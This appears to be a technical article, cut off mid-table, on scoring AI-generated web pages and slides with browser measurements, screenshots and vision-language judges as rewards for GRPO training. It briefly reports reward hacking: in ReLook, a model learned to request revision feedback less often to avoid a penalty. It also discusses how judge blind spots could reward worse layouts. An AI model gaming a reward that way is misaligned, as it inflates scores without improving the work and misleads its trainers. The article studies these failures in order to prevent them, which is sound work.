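# Judging Generated Web Pages with DOM Geometry, Computed Styles and Screenshots Together

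## What the browser can measure and what a screenshot shows

Front-end code is the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser. It consists of HTML for the content, CSS for the appearance and JavaScript for the behaviour. Language models can write it from a short description or a picture of the desired page. Unit tests are enough to check much ordinary code, such as a sorting function, but a web page can run without errors and still have its heading on top of a photograph. Developers therefore use automatic judges, which are programs that render the generated page in a browser and return a score. They rank models by their average score over many tasks, and can also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

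A judge can use two kinds of evidence, a screenshot and the browser's measurements of the page it has built, such as the position of every element or the size of the type. The screenshot usually goes to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text. A screenshot-only judge gets the screenshot and the task, while a hybrid judge gets the screenshot and the measurements. Programmatic checks apply fixed rules without any model's judgment. *WebRenderBench* (2025) divides the common rewards for design-to-code generation differently, into visual similarity to a target, tests of the code, and human or AI feedback on matters such as readability and looks.

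### From a score to a training signal

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each of these samples, called a rollout, receives a reward. *Part I* (2025) gives the formula for the "advantage" of rollout i in a group of G:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

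Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose four versions of a page earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.14, and the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. If the versions instead earn 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72, the advantages are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a difference of 0.01 from the mean the same weight as a difference of 0.2, so if the smaller difference was noise in the judge's scores, the model learns from noise. If the judge gives every version the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison. *OR Else* (2026) notes more generally that the estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards. Because the advantage measures only a completion's value relative to its peers, practitioners often sample far more answers per prompt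 than with older methods, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt and a screenshot-based reward. A sandboxed browser opens each generated page and takes full-page screenshots after loading, one second later and two seconds later, so that animations can show. Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open VLM, receives the screenshots, the user's request and the generated code, and returns one visual score. The code can't replace browser measurements, because it may specify that a card should take up half its container without giving the card's final width. If a required screenshot is invalid because the page failed to render or timed out, the reward is zero. The reward is also multiplied by a length factor, which is 1 below 12,000 tokens and falls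 linearly to 0 at 14,000.

On a 300-task subset of ArtifactsBench, a benchmark of visual and interactive pages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 21.59 points out of 100. The visual reward alone raised its score to 24.89, adding the zero rule for failed renders raised it to 25.84, and adding a revision step raised it to 27.88. In the revision step, the model can request comments from the VLM and rewrite its page, and training keeps a rewrite only if it scores strictly higher than the best version so far. Li and colleagues had first tried penalizing rewrites that made the page worse, but the model learned to request comments less often, a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

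The gains are modest but don't seem to be an artefact of the training judge. A different VLM, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave the benchmark scores. In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, the majority of five annotators preferred the trained model's page in 50 cases and the original model's in 20, with 30 ties. Gemini and the annotators judged whole pages, so the results don't show which layout faults the training removed.

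### From HTML to pixels

A screenshot is the final product of rendering, and most of the browser's measurements come from the middle of that process. Harrelson's *RenderingNG architecture*, Chrome's own account of its rendering engine, lists twelve stages, and a judge needs to know about perhaps half of them.

The browser first parses the HTML into the DOM, a tree of elements that it updates as scripts run. At this stage, a program can read which elements exist, what text they contain and how they are nested, but the elements don't have sizes or colours yet.

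The style stage applies the CSS rules to the DOM and gives every element a computed value for each property. Font size, text colour and opacity are available at this point, but positions and many sizes are not, because the browser can't convert a width of 50% to pixels until it knows how wide the container is. Scripts read styles with the function getComputedStyle, which returns some values from the style stage and others from layout. *CSS Object Model (CSSOM)*, published by the web standards consortium W3C, specifies that the function returns the computed value for most properties, but returns the "used" value, which layout produces, for the width, height, margins and padding of a displayed element. For a card with a width of 50% in a 1,200 px container, it therefore returns 600 px, which is convenient for measuring but doesn't show that the width was written as a percentage.

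During layout, the browser breaks text into lines and works out the size and position of everything on the page. It stores this geometry in what Harrelson, Cheng and colleagues, in *Key data structures in RenderingNG*, call the fragment tree. Scripts can access the result through two functions defined in W3C's *CSSOM View Module Level 1*. getClientRects returns one rectangle for each fragment of an element's box, so a link that runs over two lines has two. getBoundingClientRect returns the bounding box, which is the smallest upright rectangle that encloses all of those rectangles except any with zero width or height.

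A card or a button usually fills its bounding box, but a link in running text may fill much less of it. In a paragraph 600 px wide with lines 20 px high, a link might start 400 px into the first line and continue for 120 px on the second. Its line rectangles would measure 200 by 20 px and 120 by 20 px, a total of 6,400 square px. Its bounding box would measure 600 by 40 px, or 24,000 square px, and nearly three quarters of that area would belong to other words. A collision check looks for unintended overlaps and for elements that leave their container or the canvas. If it used bounding boxes, it would report an overlap between this link and another in the middle of the first line, although a reader would see two links side by side.

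Layout also produces scroll sizes. An element's scrollHeight is the height its content needs, and its clientHeight is the height inside its borders, less any scroll bar. If scrollHeight is 260 and clientHeight is 200, the content needs 60 px more than the box offers. The computed value of the overflow property determines whether the extra content spills over the edge, can be reached by scrolling or is hidden. On an ordinary left-to-right page, the scrolling area starts at the element's top left corner, inside the border, so content that sticks out above or to the left doesn't add to its size.

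The fragment tree leaves out transforms, the CSS operations that move, turn or scale an element after layout. The pre-paint stage collects these in a separate tree and does the same for clips, which cut off content at the edge of a container, for scrolling, and for effects such as opacity and blur. The rectangles that scripts read include transforms, so a 300 by 200 px card turned by 10 degrees gets a bounding box of about 330 by 249 px, which is 37% larger in area than the card and has four empty corners. Clips don't affect these rectangles, so an element keeps its full bounding box even when clipping hides half of it.

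The browser's paint step determines what goes on top of what. It produces a display list, a series of drawing commands ordered from back to front, and a single element can contribute several commands. In an example from Harrelson and colleagues, a negative margin pulls a grey box onto a green box that contains the words "Hello world", and the two overlap in an area of 35 by 10 px. The browser paints the green background, then the grey box, then the green box's text, so the grey box covers part of the green background but the text appears over the grey. Occlusion, the covering of one element by another, can therefore affect an element's background but not its text, and knowing that two rectangles overlap isn't enough to determine what a user sees.

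The remaining stages group the drawing commands into layers, turn them into pixels and combine the layers on the screen (compositing). Final colours first exist at this point, as do the contents of photographs and the actual contrast between white text and the part of a photograph behind it. A screenshot loses the page's structure, because it is a grid of colours with no record of which element produced which pixel or what lies behind an opaque panel.

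A screenshot also captures only one moment at one window size. Chrome can run some animations entirely in the compositing stages, without repeating layout or paint, so a card can slide across the screen while its position in the fragment tree stays the same. Measurements and a screenshot taken half a second apart may describe different states of the page. Substitute fonts cause similar problems because they change the line breaks and therefore the boxes further down. For these reasons, ReLook's sandbox replaces fonts and images with fixed local copies and controls timers and animations, which makes scores repeatable but the rendering somewhat less realistic.

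### Two cards and three gaps

Two cards, each 300 px wide and 200 px high, stand in a row with their tops level. The first starts at x = 0 and the second at x = 280. The first ends at x = 300, so they share a strip 20 px wide and 200 px high:

(300 − 280) × 200 = 4,000 square px

Each card covers 60,000 square px, so the overlap is 6.7% of each. (As a share of the area the two cover together, 116,000 square px, it is 3.4%. Published overlap rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.)

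The browser can compute how far two elements overlap more precisely than anyone could estimate it from a screenshot. But the number can be the same for a row of cards that is 20 px too wide for its container and for a hand of playing cards fanned out on purpose. It can also be the same when the outer 20 px of each card are transparent padding, so that a user sees space between the cards. A negative margin in the code suggests that the overlap is intentional, though a model can also write one by mistake.

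Spacing has the same difficulty in a milder form. Four buttons in a row have gaps of 16, 16 and 24 px, with a mean of 18.7 px and a standard deviation of 3.8 px (4.6 px with the sample formula). A rule that rewards even spacing would lower the row's score. If the fourth button is "Delete" and the other three are "Save", "Copy" and "Share", the wider gap is good design, because it keeps a destructive action away from the harmless ones. If all four are links in a menu, the wider gap is probably a mistyped margin. The standard deviation also doesn't depend on the order of the gaps, so 16, 24 and 16 px give the same 3.8 px, even though the buttons then look like two pairs.

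The good case differs from the bad one in the purpose of the elements. To work out that purpose, a judge needs the request, the words on the buttons and some familiarity with how pages look. A VLM has a fair chance of recognising a fan of cards, but it may well overlook an 8 px difference between two gaps.

### Three ways to put the evidence together

The simplest arrangement is a gate, a programmatic check that runs first and gives no credit to a page that fails, whatever it looks like. ReLook uses one when it gives zero reward to invalid renders. *WebCoder* (2026) describes a gate used while editing a site. It rejected a revision that kept five parts of a page in their old staggered layout, then accepted a second attempt that arranged them in two rows.

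Gates suit faults that have no legitimate exceptions. Failure to render is such a fault, but overlap isn't, since a gate against all overlap would give the fanned cards zero. Gates also work poorly with GRPO when failures are frequent, because a group in which every rollout fails has identical rewards and provides no training signal. Only about 40% of ReLook's pages rendered validly at the start of training. If failures were independent, all eight rollouts would fail in 0.6^8, or 1.7%, of groups, which is tolerable. In practice, failures probably cluster on the hard prompts, where the signal would be most useful. To deal with the sparse early rewards, Li and colleagues added an instruction to each prompt to write code that a browser can run, and the share of valid renders rose to about 80%.

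A second possibility is to keep the measurements and the visual verdict as separate reward channels and add them with weights:

R = w_g × geometry + w_v × visual

Some systems use a different pair of channels from browser measurements and screenshots. *Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (2026) runs the generated project in a sandbox, which yields both a reward for code that executes and diagnostics for the next edit. According to *WebCoder*, WebGen-Agent uses a screenshot score and a score from an agent that operates the page.

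Adding the scores lets a gain in one channel offset a loss in the other. With equal weights, a page with a geometry score of 0.93 and a visual score of 0.7 (total 0.815) beats one with 1.0 and 0.5 (total 0.75). That ranking is right if the overlap on the first page was harmless, but less clearly right if it hid a price. A channel's influence can also differ from its weight. If the geometry scores in a group run from 0.93 to 1.00 and the visual scores from 0.3 to 0.8, the visual channel has about seven times the range and will mostly decide the order. Trainers can rescale each channel within the group before adding, but then tiny differences in geometry count for as much as large visual ones, which is the same noise problem that arises in GRPO.

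The third way is to write the measurements into the VLM judge's prompt, next to the screenshot and the request. For example, the prompt could state that the first card runs from x = 0 to 300 and the second from x = 280 to 580. The model then has the exact figures as well as the picture, from which it might infer the intended design. This seems the most natural way to handle the two cards. However, the model may ignore the figures, and the final score is still only as consistent as the model that gives it. A long page also has far too many elements to list, so someone must choose which measurements to include.

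### Scoring the judge

To compare such arrangements, researchers check a judge's verdicts against a reference, usually human labels. A judge can raise a false alarm by reporting a fault where a user sees none, or it can miss a fault that a user sees. F1 combines both kinds of error in one number, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported faults that are real) and recall (the share of real faults that the judge reports). If there are 20 real faults and the judge reports 25, of which 15 are real, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. ROC-AUC applies when the judge gives a graded score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty page gets a higher fault score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

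Cohen's kappa measures how closely two raters agree, corrected for chance. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters when faults are rare. If two raters each call 90% of pages sound, they would agree on 82% of pages by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

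Li and colleagues support ReLook's choice of judge with agreement figures from the ArtifactsBench study. On a sample of 200 tasks, human experts and the two VLMs agreed more than 90% of the time, with a kappa above 0.85. The Spearman correlation with WebDev Arena, where web developers compare pages in pairs, was 0.87 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.83 for the Qwen model that gave the training reward. Agreement is high in both comparisons, but neither directly tests the finer judgment GRPO needs, which is the correct ranking of eight attempts by one model at the same page.

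## How well judges find layout faults from a screenshot alone

To count a judge's misses and false alarms, researchers need pages whose faults they already know. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates such pages by adding faults to sound ones. Its program takes an HTML page designed for a phone, changes one thing in the code and renders the page again. For example, it might cut the corner radius of one button from 28 to 9 px while leaving the surrounding cards unchanged. The program labels each fault with its type and the changed element's bounding box, which it reads from the DOM. It discards the altered page if the change isn't visible on the first screen. The judge gets only the screenshot, with no target design or measurements.

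The main test has 2,765 phone screenshots. Of these, 607 are clean (120 real screenshots and 487 of generated pages), and the others have one fault each. In 920 of them, the fault is something that would be wrong in any design, such as overlapping elements, a missing image, faint text or a button too small to tap. The other 1,238 have style faults, where one element doesn't match the rest of its page because its colour, surface, corners or icon has changed, or because the whole component comes from another design system.

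The judge has to draw a box around each fault. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For a card 300 px wide, a box of the right size just passes if it is 100 px too far to the side. Precision and recall are based on these matches. On a page without faults, any box or "faulty" verdict is a false alarm.

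### False alarms on clean pages

Sun and colleagues gave the same prompt to five commercial models from three companies, nine open VLMs and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. ProofJudge, in the last row, is Qwen3.5-9B after training on faults of this kind.

| Judge | Clean real pages flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
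| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83% | 89% | 21% | 33% | 2% | 0.04 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |

The five commercial judges flagged between 18 and 62% of the clean real screenshots and between 18 and 82% of the clean generated pages. Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults of the five, but it also flagged most pages that had none. The nine open models did worse, with a best F1 of 0.15. Four of them flagged nearly every clean page, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built for operating interfaces, rarely flagged anything and found none of the faults.

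These rates matter more when faults are rare, as they may be on pages from strong generators. Two commercial judges found general faults on 11 to 14% of 64 generated pages. Suppose 12 of 100 pages have one fault each. At Gemini 4 Argon's rates, the best of the five, a judge would flag about 16 of the 88 clean pages and find about 5 of the 12 faults. About three quarters of its reports would be wrong, even if it never boxed the wrong element on a faulty page.

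Most of the false alarms seem to be real errors by the judges rather than the result of wrong labels. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 wrong labels. Some "clean" pages had a fault, and some injected changes were hidden or still looked fine. But leaving these items out changed no judge's F1 by more than 0.01. In a separate check of 75 supposedly clean generated pages, at least two of three AI judges boxed the same place on 13 of them. When the pages this check found faulty were left out, Gemini 4 Argon still flagged 16% of the rest and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39%.

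The test covers only single phone screens, and its faults are artificial. As an outside check, Sun and colleagues used OwlEye, a set of 600 real Android screenshots, half of which have display problems such as missing images or overlapping text. The judge only has to decide whether each screen is faulty. Four commercial judges caught 96 to 100% of the faulty screens but also flagged 28 to 64% of the normal ones. Across 21 judges and variants, the false alarm rates on the two sets of real screenshots had a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.58 for the F1 scores on the two tests. A judge's tendency to flag normal screens seems to carry over from one test to another better than its skill at finding faults.

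### Knowing a rule and seeing it broken

The commercial models have general design knowledge. Sun and colleagues gave five of them, including two that aren't in the table, 31 text-only multiple-choice questions about general design. Each model gave readable answers to between 28 and 31 questions, and all of those answers were correct. When a red box marked the fault on a screenshot, the models named it correctly in 41 to 59 of about 70 cases. On unmarked screenshots, the commercial judges found at most half of the general faults. The items and models differ somewhat between these tests, but results get worse as the model has to get more from the image on its own.

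If so, explaining design rules in the judge's prompt probably won't help much. More reasoning didn't help either. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol at five levels of reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at three on a 138-page subset, and no level clearly beat the default by more than the difference between two runs at the same setting.

Some style faults are understandably hard to find. Of 62 icon faults that three AI judges examined closely, 43 looked normal on their page and were out of place only by one phone maker's conventions. Claude Opus 5.5 found three of those 43, and the other commercial judges found none. But even the best judge found only about a third of the 19 icons that visibly didn't match.

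### Letters that touch

A separate test of 367 text faults provides the clearest case for measurement. In one kind of fault, the program reduces a label's letter spacing by 0.08 or 0.12 em, so that its characters touch. (An em is the font size, so 0.08 em is 1.3 px in 16 px type.) In another, it widens the letter spacing of one label but leaves at least two similar labels unchanged. The test also includes 71 hard negatives, which are sound pages that resemble faulty ones. On these pages, all similar labels have the same wide letter spacing, or all similar paragraphs have the same tall lines, so the page is consistent.

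| Judge | Touching characters found | One wider label found | Broken words found | Clean pages flagged | Hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17% | 41% | 86% | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 27% | 59% | 100% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 80% | 98% | 80% | 96% |
| ProofJudge | 5% | 46% | 94% | 15% | 13% |

All four judges were good at spotting a word broken in the middle, which a reader notices as a misspelling. They were much worse at spotting faults of a pixel or two. When labels were squeezed by 0.08 em, Gemini 4 Argon found 3% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol found 9%. Claude Opus 5.5 found more, but it also flagged 80% of the clean pages in this test, so its flags are weak evidence of a fault.

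Letter spacing is a computed style, so a program can read it exactly for every label. One widened label differs from its neighbours by a known amount, and in a hard negative the difference is zero. The program would still need to know which labels belong together, and it would need to account for the font to tell whether squeezed letters touch. But neither requires estimating a gap of about one pixel from an image.

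### Finding the right element

A judge may also miss a fault because it can't locate elements precisely or because it misreads how they relate to one another. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tests both abilities by having models click on target elements. Each screenshot comes with two instructions that differ in a spatial relation, such as "left of" and "right of" the same button, so each has a different correct target. A model that always clicks the most eye-catching element gets one instruction right and the other wrong. The benchmark has 994 instructions covering seven relations.

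The best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked inside the correct element about 32% of the time. Human annotators, who had the easier task of choosing between two candidates, picked the right one 96.9% of the time. Most of the models' errors were clicks that missed both candidates, rather than confusions between left and right. These misses made up 60 to 92% of all clicks, depending on the model. When a click landed on a candidate, it was the right one 82 to 90% of the time for horizontal position, vertical position, order in a list and proximity (nearest or farthest). For containment (inside or outside a panel) and occlusion (visible or partly covered), the choice was indistinguishable from chance. For alignment, every model scored below 50% overall, mainly because of clicks that missed both candidates.

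A judge that returns a single score doesn't have to hit a small target, so the stray clicks don't show that it would miss a fault. They matter more for a judge that draws boxes, but poor aim explains only a little of the *ScreenProof* results. When Sun and colleagues lowered the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.3, Gemini 4 Argon's F1 rose only from 0.37 to 0.43.

The results for containment and occlusion are more worrying, since text that overflows its box and panels that cover a heading are faults of these kinds. But the evidence is weaker than for the other relations, because all the containment and occlusion items use synthetic screens and the models are a generation older than the commercial judges above.

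Jahin and Parvez also marked the two candidates on the screenshot, which raised GPT-5's accuracy from 30% to 87%. The marks reveal most of the answer, so this isn't a usable method, but the gain suggests that models are much better at comparing elements than at finding them.

### Noticing that something is wrong and naming it

*AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the judge's task easier by showing it two versions of a web page, one deliberately degraded. The judge had to pick the degraded version, say which of five aspects had suffered (typography, layout, spacing, style consistency or colour) and draw a box around every affected region. The benchmark had 660 pairs with 1,209 faults, and professional designers reviewed the rules for making them.

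Claude Opus 5 did best, picking the degraded version 91% of the time, but it gave a complete and correct diagnosis in only 24.7% of cases. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 88% and 19.4%. Claude Opus 5's rate of complete diagnoses fell from 37.4% on pages with one fault to 13.9% with two or three and 1.7% with four to six, although it still easily identified the worse page.

The fall is steep partly because a complete diagnosis requires every fault and no false ones. If the model diagnosed each fault independently with a probability of 37.4%, it would get two right 14% of the time, three 5% and four 2%. The actual results are about that good, so there is little sign that additional faults make each one harder to diagnose. The model's main weakness is that it diagnoses even a single fault correctly less than half the time.

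Overall scores barely reflected the faults. Deng and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max rate the original and degraded pages separately, from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions. The overall score didn't change for 83.5% of pages with Qwen3.7-Plus and 86.4% with Qwen3.8-Max. When the fault was in the typography, the typography score fell by an average of 0.03 points for Qwen3.7-Plus and 0.08 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' ratings of undamaged pages agreed moderately with those of professional designers (rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.54), so a judge can be reasonably good at ranking different websites but unable to distinguish two versions of the same page.

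### What training repairs

Sun and colleagues trained ProofJudge on 17,285 examples, 42% of them clean, with labels taken from the page code. Some examples came in pairs, one showing an intentional difference, such as a selected tab, and the other showing the same element broken. Training raised the model's F1 from 0.04 to 0.48, higher than every commercial judge's. False alarms also fell, but much of the drop came from a cutoff that keeps a finding only if the model puts the probability that the page is clean below about 1%. Without the cutoff, ProofJudge flagged 25% of clean real pages and 58% of clean generated pages, and its F1 was 0.46. The final score may be slightly too high because the researchers chose among seven variants after seeing their test results.

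ProofJudge still found only 5% of the labels with touching characters, and it found fewer style faults than Gemini 4 Argon did. It caught 71% of OwlEye's faulty screens, while the commercial judges caught nearly all of them. Training on exact labels doesn't ensure that a model learns the intended distinction. In one failed run, the researchers added 2,592 real screenshots to the training data, all labelled clean. The model learned to treat real screenshots as clean and flagged none of OwlEye's faulty ones.

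Earlier versions, which judged pages against a named brand, also went through GRPO, and there the penalties decided how the model behaved when unsure. Let p be the model's estimate that a page is clean, c the cost of a box on a clean page and s the cost of silence on a faulty one. A wrong box on a faulty page cost 0.05. Guessing then pays whenever

(1 − p)(s − 0.05) > p × c

With c = 1 and s = 0.6, this holds for any p below 0.36, and the model came to flag almost every clean generated page. With c = 1.5 and s = 0, a wrong guess was never better than silence. False alarms fell from 37% to 18%, but recall for general faults also fell, from 57% to 40%.

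Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, had more success using GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter VLM to report which of 19 principles a page breaks. The reward was the F1 of the model's answers. On 500 held-out pages, F1 over all principles rose from 36% to 84%. It rose from 4% to 94% for uneven spacing, and from 0% to 92% for content that doesn't fit its container. Principles that require comparing several elements remained difficult. The model reached only 36% on whether a main button is large enough and close enough to its context, and 55% on whether one option visually crowds out another.

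This model receives the HTML as well as the screenshot, so it isn't a screenshot-only judge. Mehta and colleagues think it learned to use the screenshots, because spacing and container faults are hard to find in the source. They may be right, but their pages set spacing through class names in the HTML, and the program that inserted the faults edited that HTML. The model may have learned to detect uneven gaps from the HTML, especially since the screenshots were so small that a 16 px gap shrank to about 6 px. They tested the model only with both inputs, so their results don't show whether it used the screenshots. Their labels also came from a larger VLM without any human check, and they trained the model only once.

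### What these errors would do to a reward

GRPO compares versions of the same page, so an error that affects all versions equally cancels out. Deng and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-5.4 rated pages 0.81 points higher than designers did on the five-point scale. Such leniency is harmless in a reward unless scores bunch up at the maximum.

Random errors waste training but favour no particular design. When Sun and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Argon twice with the same settings, it flagged three of 20 clean real screenshots the first time and one the second. Averaging repeated judgments can reduce these errors. The errors are most harmful when the judge is also insensitive, as the two Qwen models were. If seven of eight rollouts get the same score and the eighth scores slightly higher by chance, the eighth's advantage is 2.6.

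Consistent errors are worse, because every training step repeats them. Gemini 4 Argon flagged 32% of the clean pages in the text test and 56% of the hard negatives. The 32% is its background rate of false alarms, but the additional 24 points seem to be a response to the wide spacing. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to avoid generous spacing even when it is deliberate and uniform. False findings can also mislead a model that is revising its page. In a repair experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol received the code and screenshots of 85 pages, each with a style fault. It fixed 95% of the faults without any hint, but only 55% when it received Gemini 4 Argon's findings and an instruction to fix only the reported problems that were real.

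When a judge misses a fault, training doesn't push the model towards that fault unless the judge penalizes the alternatives. Suppose a label is slightly too wide for its button and wraps onto a second line. Gemini 4 Argon found 43% of such labels. If the model instead tightens the letter spacing by 0.08 em, the label may fit on one line, and the judge found only 3% of labels tightened by that much. Training would therefore favour the tightened label, although it is harder to read. A check of the computed letter spacing would catch the change every time.

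## AeSlides: rewards from geometry compared with rewards from a VLM

A check on letter spacing covers a single property. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined such checks into a reward for the whole layout. They trained the same model separately with this reward and with a VLM's scores to see which worked better. Their pages are presentation slides written in HTML, which a browser lays out and measures like any web page. Unlike a web page, which can be as long as its content requires, a slide should have a fixed 16:9 shape. In each task, the model receives the user's request, background material and the slides so far, and writes the next slide.

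Six annotators with experience in slide design labelled 2,068 slides for 21 kinds of fault. For nearly all of the slides, they also said which of two versions for the same request was better overall. Layout faults explained these preferences best, with a fitted weight of 4.43, against 2.49 for colour and style and about 1.6 each for single elements (such as images) and for content. Pan and colleagues then chose four layout faults to measure: distorted aspect ratio (56% of the slides), excessive whitespace (46.5%), visual imbalance (25%) and collision (14%).

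### What the program measures

All four metrics are programmatic checks. One uses the height of the page, one uses pixels, and two use the boxes of elements.

To find the aspect ratio, the program loads the slide in a window 1,280 px wide and 10 px high. After rendering, it takes the largest of the scrollHeight and offsetHeight values of the html and body elements. (An element's offsetHeight is the height of its box, including borders.) It then sets the window to that height and takes a screenshot, whose width and height give the ratio. The window must start short because the whole page's scrollHeight is never less than the window's height. In a window 720 px high, a slide with 400 px of content would measure 720 px and seem to have exactly the right aspect ratio.

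The reward falls off faster for slides that are too tall, which are the more common kind. If e is the natural logarithm of the measured ratio divided by 16/9, the reward is

R = exp(−16e² − 64 × max(−e − 0.04, 0)²)

The correct height is 720 px, and the second term applies only above about 749 px. A slide 800 px high gets a reward of 0.64, while a 648 px slide, which is too short by the same factor, gets 0.84. A 900 px slide gets 0.05.

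The whitespace metric uses the screenshot because DOM bounding boxes can make a slide look fuller than it is. For example, a card's box can be 600 px wide and contain only two words. The program converts the screenshot to grey and, for every pixel, computes the standard deviation of brightness in a surrounding window of 201 by 151 px. A pixel counts as empty if the deviation is below 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. Because the window is so large, almost nothing can vary within 75 to 100 px of an empty pixel, so ordinary gaps between lines or cards don't count. The program leaves out the slide's margins and calculates how much of the rest is empty.

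To detect collisions, the program first selects "visual units" by dropping invisible elements, elements with no meaning of their own and the small shapes that make up vector drawings. It then looks for boxes that overlap although neither element contains the other in the DOM, and for elements that leave their parent container or cross the edge of the slide. Watermarks, faint backgrounds, corner badges and annotation labels are exempt unless they cover the main content. The program weights the remaining cases and combines them into one score.

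Visual imbalance uses the same units. The program computes their visual centroid, which is roughly the centre of mass of the slide's content, and measures how far it lies from the centre of the slide. With coordinates from 0 to 1 in each direction, the distance is

d = √[((x − 0.5) / 0.05)² + ((y − 0.5) / 0.15)²]

The tolerances are 0.05 horizontally and 0.15 vertically. The horizontal one is smaller because people notice a sideways imbalance more easily. For a centroid at (0.58, 0.50), the vertical term is zero and d = 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6. This sideways shift is about 102 px on a slide 1,280 px wide. A downward shift of 0.08 instead gives d = 0.08 / 0.15 = 0.53.

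### Agreement with the annotators

Pan and colleagues compared the metrics with the annotators' labels. They ran the same test on three VLMs, the largest of which was GPT-5.2, and gave each one the screenshot and a description of each fault.

| Fault | F1, coin flip | F1, GPT-5.2 | F1, program | ROC-AUC, GPT-5.2 | ROC-AUC, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted aspect ratio | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
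| Excessive whitespace | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Element collision | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Visual imbalance | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The program scores higher in every row, but the F1 gap for aspect ratio overstates its advantage. GPT-5.2 accepted nearly every slide, even some that were close to square, so it found few of the faults. The program's F1 and the F2 that Pan and colleagues also report (which gives recall more weight) imply a recall of about 0.97 and a precision of about 0.72. But this fault is so common that flagging every slide would score almost as well. If 56% of the test slides have it, as in the full set, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.72. The coin flip's score suggests a share nearer 70%, which would raise that F1 to about 0.82. ROC-AUC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a cutoff. By that measure, the program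 is clearly better than GPT-5.2 and somewhat better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, which reached 0.68.

The program's F1 for collisions is only slightly higher than GPT-5.2's. Its scores imply a precision of about 0.42 and a recall of about 0.54, compared with 0.40 and 0.46 for GPT-5.2. So the program misses nearly half of the collisions that annotators marked, and more than half of the collisions it reports are false alarms.

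One reason is that collisions are rare. The coin flip's F1 implies that about 75 in every 1,000 test slides have one. Given its error rates, the program would find about 41 of them and raise about 57 false alarms. Those false alarms would affect only 6% of the 925 slides without a collision, but they would outnumber the correct reports. Pan and colleagues also point out that many cases are borderline, so the labels are uncertain.

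The rest of the difficulty is probably that rectangles don't show what the designer intended, as with the two overlapping cards. A list of exempt badges and watermarks covers only the cases someone anticipated, and Pan and colleagues list the repeated tuning of these rules as a limitation of their method. The metric is a poor detector, but with a ROC-AUC of 0.79 it can still be useful as a reward, because GRPO needs a ranking rather than a cutoff.

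The program is also faster, taking about 4 seconds per slide, including 3 for rendering, compared with about 8 for GPT-5.2. Scoring 50,000 slides, roughly the number in one training run, would cost about $200 with GPT-5.2 and $30 with GPT-5-mini. The program has no such fee, although the researchers used 20 CPU machines to render and measure the slides.

### The same model trained on two kinds of reward

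The training comparison used GLM-4.7-Flash, an open 30-billion-parameter model already trained on many slides. Pan and colleagues trained it further with GRPO on 5,704 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. The reward combined the four metrics in one set of runs, while in the other it was a VLM's overall score for each slide, from 0 to 5, based on either the screenshot or the HTML source. The researchers considered GPT-5.2 too expensive for this, so the best VLM reward came from GPT-5-mini.

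People with experience in slide design then rated the layout of slides from the stronger models. They saw all the versions for a request together, in random order and without model names. In the table, lower numbers are better for whitespace, collision and imbalance.

| Reward or model | Within 5% of 16:9 | Whitespace | Collision | Imbalance | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.55 | 3.31 |
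| GPT-5-mini, HTML only | 64% | 0.053 | 0.161 | 1.75 | 3.31 |
| GPT-5-mini, screenshot | 45% | 0.049 | 0.106 | 1.47 | 3.35 |
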